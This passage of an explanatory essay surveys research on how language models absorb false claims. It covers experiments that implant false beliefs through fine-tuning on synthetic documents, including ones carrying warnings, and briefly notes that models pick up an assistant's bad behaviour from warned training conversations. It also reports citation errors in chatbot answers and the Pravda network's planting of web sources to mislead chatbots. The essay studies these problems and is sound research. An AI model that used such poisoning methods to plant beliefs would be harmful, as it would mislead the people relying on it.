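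The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. Only the tags hinted at which definitions to rely on. When asked about the new aliases, the model gave answers that more often matched the definitions with the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the wording of both kinds about equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones, which suggested that the much larger models in everyday use might do better.

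Other results were less consistent. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, which reversed when they trained the model on all the text at once. The effect also disappeared when the name came before the alias.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a related result for pretraining on artificial text. Models stored less useful knowledge when their training data included junk text. Marking the useful text with a special token, like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced this loss, even though nobody told the models what the token meant. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that this experiment had only two artificial sources, and uses real web addresses instead.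 However, a model that learns more from good text may still believe false statements in bad text.

### Claims that came with a warning

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested a much plainer sign than a random tag. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences to the beginning and end of each document saying that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

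They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large Chinese model, on the documents for each claim, and asked each copy 50 questions. Some questions tested whether a copy was merely repeating the claim. The belief rate is the share of questions that a copy answered as if the claim were true.

| What the model had seen | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| None of the documents | 2.5% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |
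| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings and the correct facts, in training | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |

The documents without warnings raised the belief rate by about 90 percentage points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by fewer than 4 points. The model could evidently understand the warnings, because it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in a prompt. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Correcting the claim, for example by stating that the American sprinter Noah Lyles had really won the race, helped more, though it helped least with the more plausible claims.

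Training worked much better when the denial was part of the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". With documents written this way, the belief rates for the two claims tested were 0 and 7 per cent. The higher rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, a man the researchers had made up, works as a dentist. The model denied this when asked an open question but sometimes wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a gap. Many sentences about Holloway not being a dentist had linked his name with dentistry, much as Barack Obama's name can lead a model to "Chicago". When the researchers excluded the words about dentistry from what the model learned to predict, the belief rate fell to 1.6 per cent.

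Four other labels also failed, including one that called the claim fictional and one that gave it a 3 per cent probability of being true. With each label, the average belief rate in a smaller Qwen model rose from 12 per cent to over 97 per cent. Warnings on false claims also failed in the other models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The same thing can happen with behaviour. The researchers trained one model on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each introduced by a warning that the model should not respond like this. It picked up the bad behaviour about as often as a model trained without the warnings, though this did not happen with every model they tested.

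### Why training passes over the warning

A model could predict an article about Sheeran's victory by treating the victory as a fact or by learning that certain documents describe a victory that never happened. Both would fit the text, and it is unclear why training ends up with the first.

Mayne and colleagues tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained a model simultaneously on documents full of warnings and on answers to 150 questions in which it denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to deny the eruption and still predicted the documents as well as a model trained without those answers (the loss fell from 2.00 to 1.12 in both cases). But when the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the belief rate quickly rose. So the model can represent the claim as false and predict the documents equally well,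 but ordinary training moves its weights away from that state. The researchers don't know where this tendency comes from.

In a short experiment left out of the paper, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and trained the model to predict only the document. The model did not take up the claim at all, probably because it could use the paragraph to predict the document, so storing the claim in its weights would have done little to improve its predictions.

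### Why models know that Harry Potter is fiction

Critics of *Negation Neglect* objected almost at once that if training ignored labels, models would think Harry Potter is a real person, and they don't. One reply is that many web pages truthfully describe him as a character in books and films, whereas the warnings in the experiment were attached to text that asserted a falsehood. Mayne and colleagues also recall an unpublished test with equal numbers of documents that affirmed a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence. In that test, the belief rate for the more absurd claims ended up near zero.

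This reply explains famous novels better than obscure ones. If hardly anyone has written about a novel, a model may be trained on its invented facts but not on any page that describes them as invented. The model might still recognise the story as a familiar kind of fiction. When one researcher fine-tuned the model Kimi K2.5 on reports of an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023, it often recalled the earthquake while reasoning and then dismissed it as fictional, for example as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. An invented date of birth for a minor historical figure would give it no such clue.

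Critics also point out that fine-tuning on a single claim is unlike pretraining. In pretraining, a false report that Sheeran won the 100 metres would be mixed with many true ones, and a model that learned to name him as the winner everywhere would predict the true reports badly. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one false claim includes no true reports to discourage this.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, give good evidence that fine-tuning a finished chatbot can make it more likely to call fiction real, even when the training is on an unrelated subject. They trained Qwen3-14B on artificial documents describing odd behaviours of AI models, then measured how likely it was to complete a sentence about Harry Potter with "real" rather than "fictional". The probability of "real" rose from 1 to 55 per cent. When they instead trained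 the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chatbot, the probability was 25 per cent.

But the gentler method also implanted false claims. On five claims from *Negation Neglect*, it scored 82 out of 100 for implanted belief, compared with 93 for ordinary fine-tuning. So the damage to a model's sense of fiction doesn't fully explain why it takes up false claims, though these scores don't measure how well a warning would work in pretraining.

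The damage also depends on how researchers present the text. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of invented facts, and stated the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. This model could still tell real things from Hogwarts and other well-known fictions, while models trained in the usual way on a single false fact lost much of that ability.

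Pretraining on many labelled documents, along with others that coherently describe the same claims as false, might teach a model what the labels mean. Mayne and colleagues think this is worth trying, but their small attempt had mixed or negative results. In an informal follow-up by someone else, attributing a false story to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who denied it, reduced the model's belief in the story much more than simply stating that the document was false. But the experiment used only one claim, and the person who ran it later agreed that the difference was largely due to wording, or to the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim.

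Retracted scientific papers would be a more natural test, since journals often put a notice at the top and leave the text unchanged. In some rough early checks connected with *Negation Neglect*, a model gave the findings of a retracted paper when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. A person who knew about the retraction would have a reason to doubt the findings. These checks aren't conclusive, because the model had probably also been trained on copies made before the retraction.

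### How deeply a false claim takes hold

A model could repeat a false claim without using it in other tasks, and a reader might then notice the inconsistency. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 artificial documents for each. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended on the temperature but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model generally used the false facts in such tasks, except for the most absurd facts. Its answers also reflected the false facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

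Telling the model that its training had included something false, and asking it to rely on common sense, only slightly lowered the rate at which it believed the false claims. Having a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation also had only a slight effect. When the researchers put a false fact in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the model often gave it up when challenged in the same ways. Asking a model "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to find out whether it learned something from a bad source.

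Absurd claims held up less well. After training on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, a model used the wrong law to solve physics problems but could pick out the error when asked to criticise a text containing it. For the most plausible claims, even probes could not separate the false facts from true ones.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether it matters who appears to be making a claim. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known and respected people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. The model took up the claims equally well from all of these versions. Documents worked much better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but it often made the documents more generic too, so it's hard to say what caused the drop.

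This is strong evidence that models don't discount weak sources as they learn, at least in fine-tuning. The 40,000 documents agreed with each other, but they had a common origin, so their agreement made the model more likely to accept the claim without being evidence for it.

Slocum and colleagues began each document with a warning that it was artificial and false. This reduced the model's belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. Mayne and colleagues later used longer warnings, a larger model and documents they had revised to be more convincing, and found that the model could still believe even absurd claims. Slocum and colleagues did find one instruction that kept the model from believing the false facts. They trained it on conversations that began by listing those facts and telling the model to pretend they were true. When the instruction was absent,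 the model no longer answered as if the facts were true. The researchers suggest that it had learned the claims as part of a role.

### Sources that a model meets while answering

Warnings worked much better in a prompt than in training, which is encouraging for chatbots that search the web. Sutradhar and Roger also found that when an unmodified Qwen model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source, so a reader would at least know where the claim came from.

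Models also favour some kinds of source over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables about the same invented person or thing. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and came from different invented sources, such as "The Melvidra Herald" or a named individual. Neither detail was true or more plausible than the other, so the researchers could measure a model's preference by how much its choice changed when they added the sources. If a model gave one date a 50 per cent probability without sources and 60 per cent with them, its preference for that date's source was 10 points.

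Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These preferences look sensible, but they were easy to overturn. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and presented the users' version in different ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Which version the models favoured | Average shift towards social media |
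|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | The government's | 6 points |
| Two identical tables from two users | The users' | 34 points |
| The same user's table, printed twice | The user's | 30 points |

The models largely ignored a second, independent user, who could add evidence, but responded to a second copy of the same table, which adds none. This matters most when search results include several reprints of the same text.

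Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model to give the same answer with and without repetition, and telling it to consider credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79 per cent. All 13 models are old by late 2026, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so newer chatbots may do better. Asking a model which sources it prefers isn't always reliable. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one kind of source as more credible but favoured the other when their facts conflicted.

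Models can trust a source too much even when they are told exactly how reliable it is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions with four options after being told which option a predictor had chosen and how often it was right. If a predictor is right 25 per cent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other options, it is equally likely to pick any option, whether or not that option is correct, so its choice should not affect the models' answers. If it is never right, the models should rule its choice out. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases. They also moved further for a predictor that was right 1 per cent of the time than for one that was right 5 per cent of the time.

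Models also fail quite often when told to ignore a source altogether. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, includes a task in which models are given two sources to summarise and must disregard the untrustworthy one. None of the models tested did this consistently. In one comparison, the untrustworthy source influenced 43 per cent of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since overtaken both.

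Models do learn the reputations of real publications. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text treat some of eight news outlets as more credible than others, and that these differences correlate with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose judgements are contested. But a model can learn that people distrust a newspaper and still store a false claim that it learned from that newspaper.

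### Whether a model should consider the source at all

Models weigh sources very unevenly. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues that training them to judge every claim on its merits instead would also be a policy, and would need a defence like any other.

Loi begins with evidence of bias. In a preregistered study, models rated the strength of short policy arguments under the names of different organisations. Each rating came from a separate request, so that earlier ratings could not affect it. These are the average ratings, from 0 to 1, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave two arguments about American AI policy:

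| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Only the national-security argument gained from the College Republicans' name, whereas simple favouritism should have helped both arguments about equally. Loi's best explanation is that the model marked an argument down when it seemed out of character for the organisation, and some of the written assessments support this. GPT-4o showed little of this effect.

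An unexpected source can also make a claim more credible, as with the car dealer's admission. Loi found a model reasoning both ways in earlier, exploratory conversations about Germany's constitutional limit on public debt. Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument supposedly came from a Social Democratic leader, because the argument did not fit her party's views. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for reform from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument supposedly came from Christian Lindner, a politician known for strict budgets, because he would not have changed his mind lightly.

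Either reaction can be reasonable. A surprising attribution is a reason to doubt that the person said it, but if they did say it and had something to lose by doing so, that is a reason to take the claim more seriously. Neither reason affects whether the argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Loi wants models to keep these judgements separate and to state which one they are making.

Loi accepts that a model should ignore the source when it can check a claim directly, as with a mathematical proof, but most claims that models deal with can't be checked this way. A model that ignored sources would give an anonymous post about the maximum dose of paracetamol as much weight as a drug regulator's leaflet, and few people would call that neutral. Loi therefore proposes an "epistemic constitution", a public set of rules about when and how a model should take sources into account. A rule is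 acceptable if people who want to reason together could not reasonably reject it.

A defender of source-blindness could reply that ignoring sources may be safer in practice even if it is second best in theory, because models that prefer whatever appears twice may do more harm by weighing sources. This is a fair point about arguments, where the source should matter least, and Loi's experiments only test arguments. It's much less convincing for doses and dates, because a model that can't check a figure has little except the source to go on. Loi also thinks developers could not write detailed rules for every situation in advance.

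### When a claim leads back to a page that denied it

In early 2024, a Swedish team led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they published two blog posts about it, and two research reports on a site for papers that have not been peer-reviewed. The reports contained plenty of clues, including the statement "this entire paper is made up" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*). Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* recounts that several popular chatbots nevertheless told users with sore, itchy eyes that they might have it.

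The chatbots may have learned about bixonimania in training or found it through a search. Either way, someone who traced the answer would probably arrive at the fake reports. If they read only the title and the matching sentence, they would conclude that a scientific paper supported the answer, and they would have to read further to find that it did not.

The same thing could happen with a source that deserves its good reputation. Fact-checking websites often quote a false claim in full and give the verdict in a separate sentence, the layout that failed in *Negation Neglect*. Such a page could make a model more likely to repeat the claim. If the model did, the page would be one of the documents that contributed to the false answer, and a reader who saw only the website's name would trust the answer more instead of less.

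Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's true answers and 4 per cent of its false ones come mainly from fact-checking pages. The likelihood ratio is then 1/4, so a reader who was 80 per cent confident in an answer should become 50 per cent confident on learning that it came mainly from such a page. If the reader opens the page and finds that it calls the claim false, their confidence should fall much further. They can also give the whole page to the model and ask whether it supports the claim, because models are far better at using warnings in a prompt than at learning from them in training.

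## Do a model's citations make its answer more believable?

Many chatbots add numbered links or a list of references to their answers so that readers don't have to search for sources themselves. A chatbot that has searched the web can link to a page its search program fetched. But one that answers from memory writes references the same way it writes everything else, by predicting one token after another, so it may cite an article that doesn't exist.

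### References written from memory

Early chatbots often invented their references. *Cite Pretrain* lists several measurements, including a 2023 finding by Zuccon and colleagues that ChatGPT had made up 86 per cent of its references. In 2024, Chelli and colleagues found that Google's Bard invented 91.4 per cent of its references and GPT-4 invented 28.6 per cent. Even the real references were often attached to the wrong claim.

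A model can answer a question correctly without being able to name the source. *Cite Pretrain* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy on questions about scientific papers but never named the right paper. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23 per cent of its citations supported the claim. Wikipedia titles are easier to guess, because an article about a person or place is usually titled with that name. A reference written from memory is therefore little evidence that the model learned the claim from that source, even if the source is real.

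### Teaching a model to name its source

Source-aware training gives a model the source labels that ordinary training leaves out. Khalifa and colleagues made 100,000 short documents out of facts about invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works. Each document had an identifier built from the first three letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining a small model on these documents, with the identifiers included. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, teaching it to answer each question and name the document that contained the answer, and tested it on questions about the other half.

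When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could rarely name the right document in the test. The researchers think it had linked the identifier to the whole document, not to the separate facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3 per cent of its correct answers, but the training text became about 80 per cent longer and the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. A less demanding method put the identifier once at the end and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before naming it. The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

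Each fact appeared in only one original document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned it from. On the web, thousands of pages may state the same fact, so a model could cite a page that supports its answer but contributed nothing to it.

*Cite Pretrain* applies the idea to real text, with titles as identifiers. Simply adding the title to the end of each document did little. The researchers got better results by having other models write a large number of extra questions and answers. Some named a document and asked about its contents, while others combined facts from several documents and cited each one. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

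| Source of the questions | Correct citations, title added only | Correct citations, with extra questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The extra text was seven times as long as the original, so adding it to a training set of trillions of tokens would be expensive. The figures in the last two rows may also be slightly too low, because they count only the document each question came from, and another document might support the answer too.

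In both experiments, the software let the model choose only from documents that existed. This rules out invented references, but it doesn't make the model better at choosing the right one. About two in three of its citations for the science questions named a real paper that was not the one the question came from. A reader who only looked up the title would find the paper and be reassured.

### Four tests of a citation

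*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user wants to do. A reader using a citation to judge a model's answer also has to ask whether the answer depended on the source. This gives four tests: the page must exist, support the claim, and be accurate, and the answer must have depended on it.

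A citation can pass any of these tests and fail the others. In June 2025 the French broadcaster Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France's reporting. Gemini replied that according to a Radio France segment he allegedly had, and quoted the segment. The link beside this sentence led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph, and the segment was satire. This is how the two sources do:

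| Test | The Telegraph video that Gemini linked to | The Radio France segment that Gemini named |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes | Yes, but Gemini gave no link to it |
| Does it support the claim? | No, it contains none of the information in the answer | Only as a joke, and Gemini added words to a quotation |
| Did the answer depend on it? | Almost certainly not | Apparently, since the answer repeats its jokes |
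| Is it accurate? | Perhaps, but this doesn't help | It is comedy, so a reader shouldn't take it as a factual report |

A reader who glanced at the answer would have seen a respected broadcaster's name and a working link. Gemini also cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about what the gesture meant. That page credited the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled Le Monde article.

The tests of support and accuracy matter most to a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true. A page that states the claim and is reliable on the subject is good evidence for it, whether or not the model used the page. Dependence matters when the reader wants to judge the model's other statements, or can't open the page and has to assume the model read it properly.

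A citation that nobody opens may be no evidence that an answer is true. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them true, and attaches a link to every one. True and false answers are equally likely to have a link, so seeing one should leave the reader's confidence at 80 per cent. Now suppose the linked pages support 64 of the 80 true answers and 4 of the 20 false ones. A reader who opens a link should be 94 per cent confident in the answer if the page supports it, and 50 per cent confident if it doesn't.

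### How often the cited page supports the answer

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang at Stanford University asked people to check the citations of four search chatbots, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. They found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and that 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that people found most fluent and useful tended to have the worst citations, partly because the systems with better citations stuck closely to the wording of the pages.

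Even an AI search tool can give a broken link. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight of these tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and link to it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes all eight as bad at citing news. 154 of Grok 3's 200 links led to error pages.

In a medical answer, one unsupported sentence about a dose can do harm. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 common medical questions to seven models in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their program, SourceCheckup, split each answer into statements and judged whether the cited pages supported them, and doctors independently assessed the results. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web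 search, about 30 per cent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

These two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements tend to occur in the same answers. If each statement had an independent 70 per cent chance of support, an answer with five statements would be fully supported 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), but about half of the answers were fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has some reason to check the rest of that answer more carefully.

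*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest studies of AI answers about news, by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then rated 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45 per cent of the answers, and a significant problem with sources in 31 per cent, including answers that gave no source. The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72 per cent for Gemini, 24 per cent for ChatGPT, and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

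Only 20 per cent of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, so at least 11 per cent must have had seriously faulty sourcing without being seriously inaccurate. A bad citation is a reason to look for a better one, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The journalists asked the assistants to use their broadcaster's reporting where possible, then judged how well the assistants had done so. This probably made good sourcing harder than it would be for an ordinary question, and the journalists had an interest in how the assistants treated their work. The study is still good evidence that results vary greatly between products and change quickly. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent in this one. Developers have since replaced the systems that all of these studies tested, so the percentages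 are a poor guide to a chatbot in late 2026.

### Citations chosen after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. A separate program takes each sentence, searches for a page that supports it and attaches the link. It may also correct the sentence if the page contradicts it. Even a model that is given the pages before it writes may answer from memory and then cite a page that matches its answer.

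*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) distinguishes a *correct* citation, which supports the statement, from a *faithful* one, which the model actually used. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were not faithful. The paper uses the term post-rationalisation for adding a citation to a statement without having used the source. Studies that only compare the text of an answer with the text of the cited page would miss this, because a page can fully support a sentence even if the model didn't use it.

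A defender of these systems could reply that readers don't care how the model came to cite a page. A scholar who remembers a fact and then looks up a reference for it has done nothing wrong, and the reference helps the reader just as much. The reply is right if the reader opens the page and the page is reliable.

A citation is weak evidence when the program searched only for pages that agree with its answer, because a determined search can find a web page that supports almost any claim. Suppose such a search succeeds for 95 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones. Finding a supporting page then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, which would raise a reader's confidence from 80 to 88 per cent. If the program accepted only pages from a reliable reference work, and found support for 60 per cent of true claims and 3 per cent of false ones, the ratio would be 20 and confidence would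 rise from 80 to 99 per cent. The reader therefore needs to know how the program chose the page as well as what the page says. A reader who doesn't know how it was chosen can search for pages that disagree with the answer.

### When someone plants the source

A search chatbot can also cite a page that someone published to mislead it. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspected that they were aimed mainly at search engines and AI models.

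In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It phrased each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it, for 450 prompts in all. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33 per cent of their replies, and 56 replies linked directly to one of the network's sites.

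Alyukov and colleagues reached a very different result in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5 per cent of the replies. Eight per cent of the replies referred to Pravda sites, and most of these included a warning that the source was unverified or disputed.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods that the network was known to have promoted, and two of its three phrasings pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links they found to *data voids*, subjects that few reliable outlets have covered. If a story about an obscure Ukrainian official appears only on Pravda sites, a search will return those sites, whether or not anyone has influenced the model's training. The two studies also tested different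 chatbots, and the later study was small.

Both rates could be right. NewsGuard's better reflects the risk for someone who has just seen a planted rumour and asks a chatbot about it, while the lower rate is a better guide for less loaded questions. The network's method also suits a weakness in models. Schuster and colleagues found that models tend to favour whichever version of a fact appears twice, and 150 sites can supply many copies.

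The newest comparison, from August 2026, is more encouraging. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

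This test measured what chatbots said, not which pages they cited. Chatbots still cite Russian state media, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026), which covers research by Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation. A link to such an outlet doesn't always mean the answer is false. A state news agency's report can be good evidence of what the Russian foreign ministry claims, but it would be poor evidence of who shelled the monastery.

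### What readers do with citations

Readers often trust an answer more merely because it has citations. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

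The second result is harder to interpret because participants chose whether to check the citations. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to open the links. The drop in trust also may not have been bad, since someone who opens a random citation ought to trust the answer less.

Outside experiments, most people don't open the links. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. The sources' names may still affect people, since survey results in Reeves's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) suggest that trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. Relying on the brand would be sensible if the outlet had really reported the claim, but in the Radio France case the citation made a joke look like a news service's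 reporting. AI errors can also harm the news source. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Showing sources can still help people judge when to trust a model. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people questions to answer with a model's help, and varied whether its replies came with explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

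The evidence on professionals is mostly about how they feel. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, some of whom said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. One Dutch doctor chose Perplexity because it lists its sources. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reports a randomised study in which clinicians trusted an AI's recommendations much more when it split them into single claims, each linked to a medical guideline. Higher trust is an improvement if the recommendations are good. To test whether the links also protect patients from bad ones, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and count how many the clinicians caught.

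The two kinds of result probably differ because some links take more work to check than others. An answer that ends with a link to a forty-page guideline looks impressive but is tedious to check. A link from one sentence to the passage that supports it takes a few seconds to check. The reader still has to find out whether the source is reliable, which fact-checkers do by leaving the page to see what others say about its publisher.

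### Records that follow a claim back

Several proposals would let software do most of the work of checking citations. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a tool that would let a reader tap any claim and see the chain of citations behind it, down to the original data. The tool would split documents into single claims, follow each claim's references, infer likely links where an author gave none, and score the reliability of every source in the chain. It would also look for circular citations, in which two sources rely on each other and neither has any evidence.

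Such a program could have shown at once that the video linked in the Radio France answer had nothing to do with the claim. It would have had more difficulty with the Wikipedia page, where the citations led to a newspaper's paywall. Claims that a model makes from memory have no sources to trace. Forethought suggests treating an AI answer without sources as a weak source, which would give developers a reason to build systems whose answers people can check.

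The strongest doubt about this proposal, which Forethought raises itself, is that errors would accumulate as one model's judgement fed into the next, as they can along a chain of hadith transmitters. The reader would see a neat diagram even if some of its links were wrong. People may also disagree about which sources deserve a high score, and much of the system would be useful only once it covered a great many documents. Even without the rest of the system, a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it could be useful.

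Goldhaber and Sourbut's *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* proposes shared public records instead of a single system. Once a person or AI assistant had traced a claim to its evidence, others could reuse the result, add counterarguments or dispute a link. Each reader's software, rather than the records, would determine what to believe, using the sources and checkers that reader trusted. Goldhaber and Sourbut expect that most people would seldom look at the records, but that their AI assistants would.

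Goldhaber and Sourbut think the biggest challenge is getting people to adopt a system for recording the sources of claims, and they cite a long list of earlier projects that failed. Bad faith seems at least as serious a problem. Anyone who can add a record can leave out an awkward source or point to a false one, and a group that can run 150 websites could also produce thousands of plausible records. People once forged chains of transmitters for hadiths because scholars trusted reports with good chains. If software treated claims with good records as reliable, people would have a similar reason to forge records. Goldhaber and Sourbut suggest that institutions like public libraries could take responsibility for some of the records, though readers would then have to trust those institutions.

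*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, makes a broader case for provenance. It considers AI agents that gather and produce knowledge with little human input, often from one another. The paper calls for technical systems that record provenance to support other grounds for trust, such as demonstrated competence and answers that others can test and refute. These records would depend on the companies that run the agents. A company could accurately record every page its agent opened and still be unable to tell which pages, if any, determined the answer.
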